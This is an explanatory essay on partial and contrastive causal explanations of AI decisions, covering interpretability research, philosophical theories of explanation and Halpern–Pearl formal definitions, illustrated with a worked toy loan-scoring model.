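# Partial and contrastive causal explanations of AI outcomes, and how much transparency different situations require

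## What it means to explain an AI outcome in part

A causal explanation of an AI outcome describes what caused a particular output, decision or action of an AI system, and how that outcome would change if the causes changed. Employers, hospitals and courts use AI systems to help sort job applicants, diagnose patients and decide on bail. The people affected often want to know the reasons for a decision, as do the engineers who build the systems and the investigators who look into their failures. Explainable AI, the research field that tries to provide these explanations, began with the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1970s and revived in the 2010s as systems that learn from data became common.

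An AI outcome depends on the input, the model, the data behind the model, the hardware, and somebody's decision to use a computer, and anyone who explains the outcome selects only a few of these causes. Much of the argument about transparency in AI is about which causes an explainer can leave out without loss, and how that depends on who is asking, what they expected instead, and what they plan to do with the answer.

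### Trained models and their weights

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long calculations. The input (a photograph, a sentence, a loan application) goes in as a list of numbers. Simple units called neurons each multiply some of these numbers by stored numbers called weights, add up the results, adjust the total slightly and pass it on to further units. This repeats through layers of neurons until the last layer produces numbers that the software converts into an answer, such as "cat" or the next word of a sentence.

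Developers start with random weights, run an example through the network and measure how far the answer is from the one they wanted. A program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. The trained model consists of a few pages of arithmetic code and a very large table of weights. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a modern system has millions of neurons and trillions of connections, and whoever runs the computer can look at all of them.

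Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a complete description of a network is not enough to explain how it works. The makers of an image-recognition network have every weight and can compute any intermediate value, so in a sense they have such a description. Yet beyond pointing at the weights, nobody could tell them how the network sorts cats from dogs, or how a similar network picks one move over another in Go.

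They think the problem is that the description cannot be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows such a short list for Go, and any handful of rules omits much that matters to good play. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph-sorting task, had stalled at about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier for a human to read.

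Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledged that the company still did not understand how its models do most of what they do. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that bad tools and a failure of imagination had made networks look more opaque than they are. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A commentary by thezvi, *I Can See Everything*, quotes his preliminary estimate of roughly 90% for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, but warns that the rise from 1.7% is not a like-for-like comparison.

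This is progress on what the parts of a network respond to, but it does not yet explain why the network produced a particular output. Neel Nanda, who studies the insides of models at Google DeepMind, objected that a neuron with an innocent main meaning could do something else in combination with other neurons, so a complete picture is hard to guarantee. Even with a reliable dictionary of neurons, a person asking about one output would want to know which of the many active neurons helped cause it.

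### Causes as difference-makers

A common way to make "cause" precise is to imagine changing one thing at a time. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) adopts a version of this idea from the philosophy of science, on which X causally explains Y if and only if changing X, while holding the other causes fixed, goes along with a change in Y or in the chance of Y. Such an X is a difference-maker. Suppose an algorithm rejects a job application, but the applicant would have got the job if the references had been better and everything else in the application had stayed the same. Then the references were a difference-maker, and citing them explains the rejection.

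The condition about other causes excludes mere correlation. For example, a lender may refuse applicants from one district more often than others only because incomes there are lower. If changing only the district on the form would not change the decision, then the district did not cause it, however well it predicts refusals. The mention of chance covers cases where a cause makes an outcome more likely but not certain. Most chatbots, for example, choose their words partly at random.

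The test does not refer to weights. Vaassen compares this to a volume switch. A person can understand that moving the switch changes the loudness without knowing how it does so. Similarly, reference letters may make the difference to a hiring algorithm's decision even if no line of its code mentions them. So a person can have a causal explanation without having the weights. Having the weights is also not enough to provide one, as with the engineers in Lillicrap and Kording's example.

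Vaassen defines an AI system's transparency to someone as the degree to which that person is "in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes". The system is more opaque to them the further they fall short of this. Grasping an explanation means, roughly, knowing what caused the outcome and understanding how changes in those causes would change it.

Whether a system is transparent or opaque depends on the person. A hiring system may be fairly transparent to the firm that built it and opaque to an affected person, meaning someone it helps make a decision about. It may be opaque for different reasons. An organisation may not disclose how its system works, or that it uses one at all. The person may lack the training to follow the explanation, or even experts may not understand the model. Disclosure solves the first problem but does little for a person without the training, and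 if experts do not understand the model, there is no explanation to disclose.

The definitions also cover outcomes that have not happened. For example, a student considering a job application can learn that she would be rejected this year because she has not finished her degree. This hypothetical causal explanation may be more useful to someone making plans than a letter giving reasons after a rejection.

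Vaassen points to two ways in which a system can be partly transparent to a person. She may understand how it arrives at some outcomes but not others, or she may know only some of the causes of a single outcome. Researchers who study language models are in both positions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps by which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku turns a prompt into a response, using a stand-in for the model built from parts that are easier to read. By their own rough estimate, they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there their findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their diagrams include "error nodes" for whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce, so a reader can see roughly how much is missing but not what it is.

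A partial explanation gives only some of the causes of an outcome, or holds in only some of the situations the questioner considers possible. Vaassen imagines a government hiring system that rejects everyone without a university degree, except people who score above 150 on an IQ test and can demonstrate a staunch unwillingness to believe conspiracy theories. If a candidate who has never taken the test is told that she would be rejected because she has no degree, the explanation is right in most of the situations she might be in, but wrong in the few where she meets both conditions for the exception.

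### True explanations that do not inform

An explanation can be partial and still be good. A hiring committee that reports "Candidate A's references are unconvincing" leaves out what happened in its members' brains, and people still accept the explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophical and psychological work on explanation, Miller (2018) concludes that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event. Most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops, though the full chain of causes runs back to the Big Bang.

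Still, some selections are useless, and Vaassen gives an example at each extreme of detail. In one, a rejected applicant learns that the application activated node 64879508, which activated node 0540324875 but inhibited node 45009783245, and that this pattern happens to produce a rejection. In the other, the applicant learns that submitting an application caused the rejection letter. Both explanations are true in the story, and both plausibly pass the difference-maker test, since a different pattern of activation could have led to a different result, and without an application there would have been no letter.

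The list of nodes is too inclusive because it describes the system's workings in detail that the applicant cannot connect with anything she knows or could change. The list has only three nodes, but on Vaassen's account she lacks the background knowledge to understand what they do. A full list would also be too long. An engineer with a map of the network might learn something from the three-node list, as one would expect if transparency is relative to a person. The explanation that cites the act of applying is too thin. Everyone who received a letter had applied, including the people who got the job, so it doesn't show what set this applicant apart.

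When software extracts a chain of causes from a model and displays it, Miller counts this as causal attribution, which is only one part of explaining. He does not think a layperson could interpret such a chain for most AI models, however it is presented, so someone still has to select which causes to present.

Selecting causes is risky because the explainer may omit the detail that mattered or mistake a correlation for a cause. Vaassen grants this but denies that it is peculiar to AI, since an explanation of any event omits an enormous amount that contributed to it. He thinks it is an open empirical question, to be answered case by case, whether a given method reliably picks out the right causes in the setting where people use it. If so, argument alone will not settle how much an explanation may leave out, although philosophers do have competing theories of which causes are relevant. Vaassen's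 own ethical concern is how much control people have over their lives when they cannot tell what drives the decisions made about them.

### The foil

The applicant who got the thin explanation wanted to know why she was rejected rather than given an offer. The offer is the foil, the alternative outcome that a person asking "why" has in mind, often without mentioning it. A contrastive explanation explains why one outcome occurred rather than a foil.

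Miller illustrates this with the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The questioner may be wondering why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth, rather than Michael, opened it. Each question has a different answer. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed. It doesn't help a questioner who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would have been an equally good reason to do that.

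The foil is a different outcome. It is easy to confuse with the "what if" in the difference-maker test, where we imagine a different cause, such as better references, and work out what would have followed.

A foil usually makes explaining easier, because the explainer can leave out causes that the actual outcome and the foil share, and need not even know all of them. The difficulty is identifying the foil. People are good at inferring it from wording and tone of voice, but the designers of an AI system that answers why-questions have to build in a way to ask for it or guess it. If the system guesses wrong, it can give a true answer to a question the user didn't ask.

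### A loan model

An invented lender makes these ideas easier to check by hand. It gives every applicant a score:

Score = 20 + income − debt + 5 × years in job − 10 × missed payments

Income and debt are in thousands. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 30, sends scores from 30 to 39 to a human reviewer, and approves scores of 40 or more. Ana has an income of 30, a debt of 10, one year in her job and two missed payments.

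| Item | Ana's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | 20 |
| Income (thousands) | 30 | +30 |
| Debt (thousands) | 10 | −10 |
| Years in job | 1 | +5 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −20 |
| **Score** | | **25** |

Ana's score of 25 is below 30, so the lender refuses her. The question "Why did the lender refuse Ana?" has two natural foils, approval and referral to the reviewer, and the answer may be different for each.

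The model is far simpler than anything a network learns. It has four weights, a starting value and two cut-offs, all attached to things with ordinary names, and each input adds or subtracts its points regardless of the other inputs. Anyone who sees the formula can therefore work out what would have changed a decision, which Lillicrap and Kording could not do with their networks. But even this model is opaque to Ana if the lender sends her only the word "refused".

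## Philosophical arguments about which causes explain

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what someone in Ana's position would need to hear, though their examples are mostly car crashes, diseases and decaying atoms. Their theories reached AI research largely through Miller, who surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

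### The whole causal history

Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. In his example, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car together cause a crash. Without any one of them, the crash would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Each of these has its own causes, which are also causes of the crash, so the history includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. When one person calls the tyre "the cause" and another blames the drink, Lewis thinks they disagree only about which part of the history matters most for a particular inquiry.

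Someone can give information about a causal history without naming a cause. If a CIA man was present when a foreign dignitary dropped dead, the answer "just coincidence" explains his presence by ruling out a plot. Lewis therefore thinks that people can have more or less of an explanation, and that every answer to a why-question is partial.

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, described partial explanations as parts of an "ideal explanatory text". This text would set out every cause of an outcome and every link leading up to it, with the mechanisms and laws behind them, at every level of detail. Scientists try to become able to fill in any part that someone might ask about, rather than to write the whole text, which might be infinitely long.

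Railton argues that an ordinary remark explains an event to the extent that it would help someone who lacks the "ideal explanatory text", the complete account of why the event happened, answer questions about what that text contains. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" gives a central part of the explanation but omits radioactive decay and how the counter works. Railton places the remark partway up a continuum of how much statements explain, well below a physics textbook.

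For Ana, the ideal text would contain the scoring formula, her four figures, the lender's reasons for choosing the formula's weights, and the movements of electrons in the lender's computer. For a neural network, it would contain every weight, so Lillicrap and Kording's engineers already have a large part of it.

Neither account by itself does much to separate useful selections from useless ones. Both rejected applicants in Vaassen's examples, the one given the list of nodes and the one told "you applied", received true information about a causal history. Railton admitted that under his measure even the remark that the ideal text is more than a hundred words long counts as explanatory information, though he ranked it near the bottom.

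Lewis could fault both answers. His list of ways explanations fail includes giving people more than they can handle, which fits the answer about the nodes, and giving them weak or stale news, which fits "you applied". But he pointed out that the same list would apply to a description of Melbourne's rail and tram network. He thought these were faults in informing people about anything, and that explanation has no special rules about them. Other philosophers thought there was more to say about which causes to pick.

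### Contrast and relevance

The extinction of the Irish elk depended on its speed, its hooves, its food supply and much else, yet biologists explain it by the huge antlers that sexual selection favoured. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, thought that context determines which causes explain an event. He quoted an example in which a physician explains a road death by multiple haemorrhage, a barrister by the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder by a defect in the brakes, and a town planner by the tall shrubbery at the turning.

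These answers don't simply add up to one bigger answer, because they hold different things fixed. The planner finds that lower shrubs would have made a difference given the bad brakes, while the mechanic finds that better brakes would have made a difference given the shrubs.

On van Fraassen's account, context determines two things. One is the contrast class, the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, which includes the foil. Suppose a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis, a disease that affects some people with untreated syphilis. "Because he had untreated syphilis" is a good answer if she is comparing him with her other sons. But her question has no answer if she is comparing him with the members of his country club, who all have untreated syphilis too.

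Context also determines the relevance relation, or the kind of factor that counts as an answer. A father asks his son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is cheeky if the father wanted to know whether visitors are coming, but it tells him what he needs to know if they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit.

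The contrast class rules out "you applied" as an explanation, and the relevance relation rules out the list of nodes, at least for an applicant.

The weakness of van Fraassen's account is that it depends heavily on a relevance relation he said little about. He let context determine the choice only among factors that science already recognises as relevant, which excludes astrology. But Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that he left relevance itself unanalysed. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) remark in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* that saying what relevance is seems to be exactly the job of a theory of explanation.

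"Favouring" one alternative is also hard to define. Van Fraassen considered Bengt Hansson's proposal that a good answer makes the actual outcome more probable than the average alternative. By that standard, taking vitamin C explains why someone recovered from a cold, because recovery is nearly certain for people who take it. The proposal doesn't account for the fact that recovery is just as certain for people who don't. A loan applicant's district could pass the same test even if it had no effect on the lender's decision.

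Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) bases contrastive explanation on causes instead of probability. Under his Difference Condition, someone explaining why P happened rather than Q has to cite something that helped cause P, and there must be no corresponding event among those that led to Q not happening. For example, Jones rather than Smith got paresis because Jones had syphilis and Smith did not.

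Lewis similarly explained why one event happened rather than another by citing a cause of the first that would not have been part of the history of the second. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains doesn't explain the choice, because it would also have been part of the history of a trip to any of the others.

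Lipton pointed out that some causes satisfy this rule without explaining the choice. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still have played no part in a trip to Oxford, so it would satisfy the rule. But it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, since both had invited him. The Difference Condition excludes the Monash invitation because the Oxford invitation is a corresponding event.

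When a hiring system rejects an applicant, the Difference Condition rules out "you applied" as an explanation, since successful applicants also applied. It doesn't rule out the activity of the system's nodes, because a successful application would have produced a different pattern of activity. A foil therefore reduces the number of causes to mention but doesn't settle how finely to describe the rest.

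Contrastive questions are also hard to answer when chance is involved. Lewis and Railton agree that nobody can explain why a truly random process gave one result rather than another, although one can explain how the result came to have the probability it had. Chatbot software usually computes its "random" numbers from a fixed formula and a starting number called a seed, so the seed is often a correct explanation of why a chatbot wrote "glad" rather than "happy". Hardly anyone would want that explanation. There is a better answer to the question of why "glad" was a likely word at all, which is based on the prompt and the training.

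### Ruben's objection

David-Hillel Ruben, in *Explaining Explanation* (1990), argued that philosophers don't need to treat contrastive questions as a separate kind. He took "Why P rather than Q?" to mean "Why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about two facts. When P excludes Q, explaining P even seems enough to explain why Q didn't happen. If a lender refuses Ana, that rules out referring her to the reviewer, so a full explanation of the refusal would serve for any alternative she might have in mind.

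Lipton replied that explaining both facts together takes more than answering the contrastive question. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers* and did not see *Candide*, because it leaves out why he went to the theatre at all.

A defender of Ruben can answer that the preference explains part of the joined fact, and that "rather than" only signals which part the questioner wants explained. Lewis held a similar view. He treated "rather than" as one of several ways to indicate what sort of information the questioner wants, like the phrase "in economic terms".

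On both readings, someone designing an explanation of an AI outcome has to consider the foil to know which part of the explanation to give. The readings differ on whether that part can be complete. On Lipton's, a single difference between the actual case and the foil can fully answer the question, whereas on Ruben's it is always part of a longer answer that the explainer could have given.

### The right amount of detail

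Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) describes a pigeon trained to peck only at red things, who pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Because it was scarlet" is too specific an explanation, since she would also have pecked at crimson, and "because it was coloured" is too general, since she would have ignored blue. Yablo calls the triangle's redness proportional to the pecking because it includes enough to cause the pecking and nothing unnecessary.

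In Ana's case, a score of exactly 25 is too specific a cause of the refusal, because the lender would also have refused her at 12 or 29. A score below 40 is too general, because at 35 her form would have gone to the reviewer. The proportional cause is a score below 30. If she asks instead why the lender didn't approve her, the proportional cause is a score below 40, so the right level of generality depends on the outcome she asks about.

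Proportionality counts against both bad explanations. The pattern of nodes is too specific, since many other patterns would presumably have led to rejection, and the fact that Ana applied is too general, since plenty of people apply without being rejected. But a perfectly proportional cause may not help anyone. "The network was in one of the states that lead to rejection" is neither too specific nor too general, yet an applicant could have worked it out from the rejection letter. Even "your score was below 30" doesn't tell Ana what lowered her score.

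Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), gave a procedure for removing detail from a causal explanation. One starts with a description of the causes that is full enough to guarantee the event, then deletes or loosens anything one can while the rest still guarantees it. The causes that cannot be deleted are the ones that made a difference. The gravity of Mars acted on Rasputin as he died, but it made no difference, because the other causes guarantee his death without it.

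None of Ana's four figures can be left out of the explanation, because she would have scored 45 with no missed payments, 35 with no debt, 30 with two years in her job, and any score at all with a large enough income. But her income can be stated less exactly, because "an income under 35" guarantees a refusal as well as "an income of 30" does, if the other figures stay the same. Alternatively, her debt can be loosened from 10 to "more than 5". Both can't be loosened that far at once, since a person with an income of 34 and a debt of 6 would score 33. So even in this toy model there is more than one way to finish trimming the explanation, and the result still has four parts.

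Strevens also requires that the cases a description covers work in causally similar ways, so that it can't be loosened into a long string of "either this or that". This would exclude many of the unhelpful proportional causes above. On his account, an explanation leaves out the particular nodes if other nodes would have done the same. "You applied" fails to explain a rejection because applying doesn't guarantee one. "Your references were unconvincing" doesn't guarantee one either, yet people accept it. Either they fill in the rest from what they already know, or his standard is stricter than theirs.

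The difference-maker test that Vaassen adopts comes from James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). For Woodward, an explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. He also prefers stable dependences, which Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, describes as those that still hold under a wide range of changes in background circumstances.

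Woodward used an example from Lewis in which a professor writes a strong reference, and the candidate gets a job that would have gone to somebody else. The disappointed rival moves to another city, meets someone and has children. Those children would not exist without the letter, but that dependence would have failed if almost anything along the way had gone differently, so people hesitate to say that the letter caused them to exist.

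Stability is a good reason to cite the applicant's weak references rather than the model's nodes. If the company retrains its hiring model next year, the same nodes may serve quite different functions, while weak references may well still lead to rejection. Someone planning to apply again needs an explanation that will still hold then. But stability does not rule out "you applied" as an explanation. There can be no rejection without an application, whatever else changes, so this is about the most stable dependence in the case. Its drawback is that it answers only one what-if question, which the applicant had no reason to ask.

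### Whether causal explanation suits AI

All of these accounts assume that a good explanation is true. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Andrés Páez doubted that explanations of opaque models should start from this assumption. People who use such models seldom receive a true causal account of an output, and instead get a simpler model that behaves similarly. Páez proposed starting with understanding, which he treated as something particular users achieve in particular settings, and judging the simpler models by whether they help people achieve it.

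In *What Is Interpretability?* (2021), Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher examined four standard philosophical accounts of explanation, some based on laws and some on causes and mechanisms, and argued that all four apply to neural networks as they do to anything else. They argued that a complex explanation is harder to follow but is still an explanation. Users instead lack an interpretation, they said, meaning a second explanation that they can follow, made from the one they can't.

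The two sides are partly talking about different things. Erasmus and colleagues are right that an explanation can exist when nobody understands it, but the system is then still opaque by Vaassen's definition, because transparency requires that people be in a position to grasp the explanation. Páez is right that grasping matters, but a user who is comfortable with a substitute that misstates the causes hasn't grasped why the outcome happened. Yao separates the two questions. One can check whether an explanation is accurate and whether it produces understanding, and it may pass only one of these checks.

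Yao also gives a reason to expect several correct explanations of one output. Someone asking why a model labelled an image as it did may want to know which features of the image mattered, or how the labels were distributed in the training data. Each answer identifies a different point at which someone could intervene to change the result, and neither replaces the other.

Stand-ins like Páez's are common. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) observed that the vast majority of work on explainable AI produces simplified approximations of a complicated model. It compared these to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows the limits of such a model can use it to answer what-if questions, but a layperson who takes it as a description of how the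 system works can be badly misled.

A common kind of stand-in for an AI model gives each feature a single number for its importance. An example adapted from Miller shows how this can mislead. A creature with six legs and four wings is probably a bee. With three wings, it is probably a bee that has lost one, but with two it may well be a fly. It is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. No single number for wings can be right here, because their effect depends on how many change and on the number of legs.

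Will Fleisher argued in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that inaccuracy alone is no reason to reject a simplified model of an AI system. In his view, the model can work as an idealisation, a deliberate falsehood that leaves out something unimportant for the purpose. Physicists, for example, understand real slopes better by reasoning about frictionless planes.

This seems right, but it makes the value of a stand-in depend on whether the omitted parts are unimportant to the outcome. A rule that ignores the loss of one wing is a harmless idealisation for the three-winged bee but an error for the fly. Physicists have centuries of experience in judging where friction matters, whereas Mittelstadt and colleagues complained that AI researchers generally avoided testing their approximations or working out where they hold. Fleisher's excuse doesn't apply to an untested stand-in.

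### Explanation or communication

Páez's dispute with Erasmus and colleagues is a version of an older one about whether suiting an explanation to its audience is part of explaining or only part of communicating. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, took the second view and counted Railton as an ally. For them, explaining an event means fitting it into patterns that exist in the world whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. Strevens thought philosophers should study how scientists communicate only as an astronomer might study atmospheric distortion, to see the stars more clearly.

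Van Fraassen imagined a being that knows the complete causal history of everything. If this being has no interests, no why-question occurs to it, so it has no explanations, only the information needed to answer anyone else's questions. He compared being an explanation to being a neighbour, which a person can only be in relation to someone else.

*Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) reports that Salmon complained that a purely pragmatic theory has no room for objective relevance, and recommended Railton's ideal text as a remedy. The ideal text contains facts that do not depend on the audience, but it does not determine which of them to give, and Railton himself said that explainers would fit what they provide to the context. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether "explanation" means the full set of facts or the selection from it, and the two camps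 could still agree on what to tell Ana.

Harding and colleagues offer the most recent reply. They keep one objective requirement, that "because" must introduce an actual cause, and try to derive the other features of a good explanation from how people talk to each other. A partial explanation, for instance, can convey causes it doesn't mention. When Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned and she says "I was just in Rome", he infers that it was sunny there.

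An explanation can also convey something by leaving a cause out. For example, Bob forgets Charlie's birthday, and a week later he turns up late to meet Charlie and finds him cross. Alice tells Bob that Charlie is cross because Bob was late. Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, but now he can infer that the forgotten birthday was not, since Alice would have mentioned it. If people read letters from lenders and employers in this way, an applicant who sees only "unconvincing references" will conclude that the rest of the application was fine. Software that reports only one cause when others also contributed would mislead that applicant without stating anything false.

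A shorter explanation is not always better either. In another of their examples, two flatmates have been drinking Bob's milk, and he wants to speak to whoever is responsible. An answer that names only one of them is true and brief, but Bob won't know to speak to the other, who can keep drinking his milk.

Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is by comparing how well the listener can be expected to do with and without it. In their example, a house with a thatched roof catches fire after a drought. Bob, a neighbor whose roof is also thatched, does not know whether such fires result from thatch alone, from drought alone, from either, or only from both together, and he considers these four possibilities equally likely. Replacing his roof is worth 0 to him. Keeping it is worth 1 if drought alone causes fires, and −1 otherwise. In fact, such fires require both thatch and drought,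 so "because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true.

In the model, Bob usually but not always picks the better option. His chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power β × its expected reward, where a larger β means a more reliable chooser. Setting β to 1 and letting Bob take each answer at face value gives these results:

| What Bob hears | Expected reward for keeping the thatch | Chance that he replaces it |
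|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.50 | 62% |
| "Because of the thatch" | −1.00 | 73% |
| "Because of the drought" | −0.33 | 58% |

Each answer rules out one of the four possibilities, so they are equally informative, but only the thatch answer helps Bob. The drought was a real cause, but hearing about it leaves him slightly more likely to make the wrong choice than if Alice had said nothing.

The result depends on what Bob is like. If he always took the better option, he would replace the roof in all three rows and neither answer would help him. If he started out fairly sure that drought alone was to blame, only the thatch answer would change his mind. So the same true answer can be valuable, useless or harmful, depending on the listener's beliefs and the decision he faces.

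This supplies the analysis of relevance that van Fraassen left out, at least when the explainer knows what the listener has to decide. When the explainer doesn't know, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to be able to change outcomes of that kind in general. They also assume that the explainer is trying to help. But a lender that expects a lawsuit may prefer to give Ana whichever true answer is least useful to her, and she can't use a theory of good conversation to detect this.

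Philosophers also cannot find out by argument what people actually find informative. They usually describe a case and ask which answer sounds right, but this method does not reliably produce agreement. Van Fraassen collected four opinions on which factor people single out as "the cause". Lewis White Beck said it is the factor we control most, Ernest Nagel said it is often one we don't control, R. B. Braithwaite chose the unknown factors, and David Bohm chose the most variable ones.

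Miller similarly thinks the experts who understand an AI model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation of it is useful to a layperson. The same may be true of philosophers who have spent years thinking about explanation. It takes experiments to find out whether rejected applicants draw Bob's inferences from a letter, and tests on a hiring system to find out whether references affect its decisions. Those tests need a more exact definition of a partial or contrastive explanation than examples about pigeons and porch lights provide.

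## Formal definitions of partial and contrastive explanation

Computer scientists have turned several of these philosophical ideas into definitions whose conditions can be checked by calculation. Most start from a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. These definitions take the model as given, so they determine what would explain an outcome if the model were right.

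### Causes in a structural causal model

The loan formula is a small structural causal model. Factors outside the model determine Ana's income, debt, years in her job and missed payments. One equation turns those four figures into a score, and another turns the score into a decision to refuse her, send her form to a reviewer or approve her. A "context" is a complete setting of the outside factors, and it determines everything else. To find out what would have happened if Ana had had no debt, we set her debt to 0, overriding whatever normally determines it, and recalculate her score, which comes to 35.

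Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when another cause would have produced B in A's absence. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) describes a hiring process in which Billy rejects all religious applicants and Cindy rejects all the others. If a religious applicant had not been religious, Cindy would have rejected her. Her religion therefore fails the but-for test, even though it is the reason Billy rejected her.

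Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an "actual cause" handles such cases by holding some facts fixed. In Halpern's modified version, which Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, set out, one or more facts are an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. the facts and the outcome both occurred;
2. the outcome would not have occurred if the facts had been different and some set of other variables (possibly none) had kept the values they actually had;
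3. no smaller part of the facts passes the second test.

Cindy did not reject the religious applicant. If we hold that fixed and suppose the applicant is not religious, the applicant gets the job, so her religion is an actual cause of her rejection.

All four of Ana's figures are actual causes of her refusal, since a change in any one of them could have raised her score to 30. But debt is not an actual cause of the lender not approving her, because approval requires 40 points and clearing the debt would have left her at 35.

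### What the questioner does not know

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, distinguish causes from explanations by considering what a person already knows. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. Someone who already knows that he worked with asbestos for years learns nothing from being told so, but may want to know how asbestos fibres cause cancer. Someone who knows how the fibres cause cancer, but not that he worked with asbestos, needs to be told about his job.

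They represent a person's uncertainty by the set of contexts she considers possible. One or more facts, X, explain an outcome to her if they meet four conditions:

- EX1: The outcome occurs in every context she considers possible. She accepts that it happened.
- EX2: In every such context where X is true, X is a "sufficient cause" of the outcome. By this they mean that X passes the first two tests for an actual cause, in their original form, but may include unnecessary parts.
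- EX3: No smaller part of X satisfies EX2.
- EX4: X is true in some of the contexts she considers possible and false in others, so it would be news to her.

Suppose Ana knows the formula and her other three figures, but doesn't know whether the lender has recorded one missed payment or two. She receives a letter stating only that the lender did not approve her loan. Either number is consistent with the letter, because one missed payment gives a score of 35 and two give 25, so EX1 holds. If there were two, they caused the decision, because with none she would have scored 45, so EX2 holds too. "Two missed payments" is a single fact that she wasn't sure of, so it also meets the last two conditions and explains the decision to her.

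If the letter says "refused", Ana can work out that the lender recorded two missed payments, since one missed payment would have sent her form to the reviewer. That leaves her with only one possible context, so EX4 fails. By this definition, nothing explains the refusal to her, because she already knows why it happened.

A cause can also fail to be an explanation because it leaves too much open. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, a forest fire can be started either by two arsonists' matches together or by lightning alone. If both arsonists dropped matches, each is a cause of the fire. But naming only one doesn't explain the fire to someone who thinks that arsonist may have acted alone on a day when lightning struck, and would only prompt a search for an accomplice. Naming both arsonists does explain the fire to that person.

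The four conditions do not require the explanation to be true. "One missed payment" meets all four for the Ana who got the vaguer letter. Halpern and Pearl point out that one can add a requirement of truth, and anyone who applies their definition to letters from lenders should do so. Otherwise, explanations could satisfy the definition without being faithful, meaning that they don't match what produced the outcome.

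EX4 causes a more awkward problem, because a real applicant probably knows her own payment record and lacks only the formula. Halpern and Pearl extend their definition to people who are unsure which causal model is right. An explanation then has two parts, some information about the model (such as "each missed payment costs ten points") and some facts. But the extended EX4 still requires the facts to be new to the person. Read strictly, it leaves an applicant who lacks only the formula with no explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the example of the man who needed to hear about asbestos fibres.

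Later authors have loosened the condition. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) uses a version in which a fact the person already knows can be an explanation, but only a trivial one. Harding and colleagues also start from a listener who considers a set of situations possible, but they keep only EX1 of the four conditions.

### Partial explanations and their goodness

Everyday explanations often fail EX2. For example, "she went to the Canary Islands" seems a good explanation of Victoria's tan, but it fails EX2 because it might have been cloudy there and she might have got her tan at a salon, in which case the trip did not cause it. Halpern and Pearl therefore call the trip a partial explanation and measure how good it is.

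To calculate the goodness of X as a partial explanation, one removes the contexts in which X is true but isn't a sufficient cause of the outcome. X is a full explanation relative to the contexts that remain, and its goodness is their probability given that X is true. If, given that Victoria went to the islands and came back tanned, the probability that it was sunny is 0.9, then the trip explains her tan with goodness 0.9. A full explanation has goodness 1.

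Now suppose Ana doesn't know which of two lenders handled her application. She gives probability 0.8 to the lender with the formula, and 0.2 to one that refuses every income under 35 and ignores payment history. She still doesn't know whether the file shows one missed payment or two, which leaves four contexts:

| Lender | Missed payments | Decision | Did the missed payments cause the non-approval? |
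|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1 | Reviewer | Yes |
| Formula | 2 | Refused | Yes |
| Income only | 1 | Refused | No |
| Income only | 2 | Refused | No |

The lender doesn't approve Ana in any of the four rows, as EX1 requires. To test "two missed payments" as an explanation, we remove the last row, where it is true but not a cause. In the other three rows, it meets all four conditions. Its goodness is the probability that Ana is in one of those three rows, given two missed payments. This equals the probability of the formula lender, 0.8.

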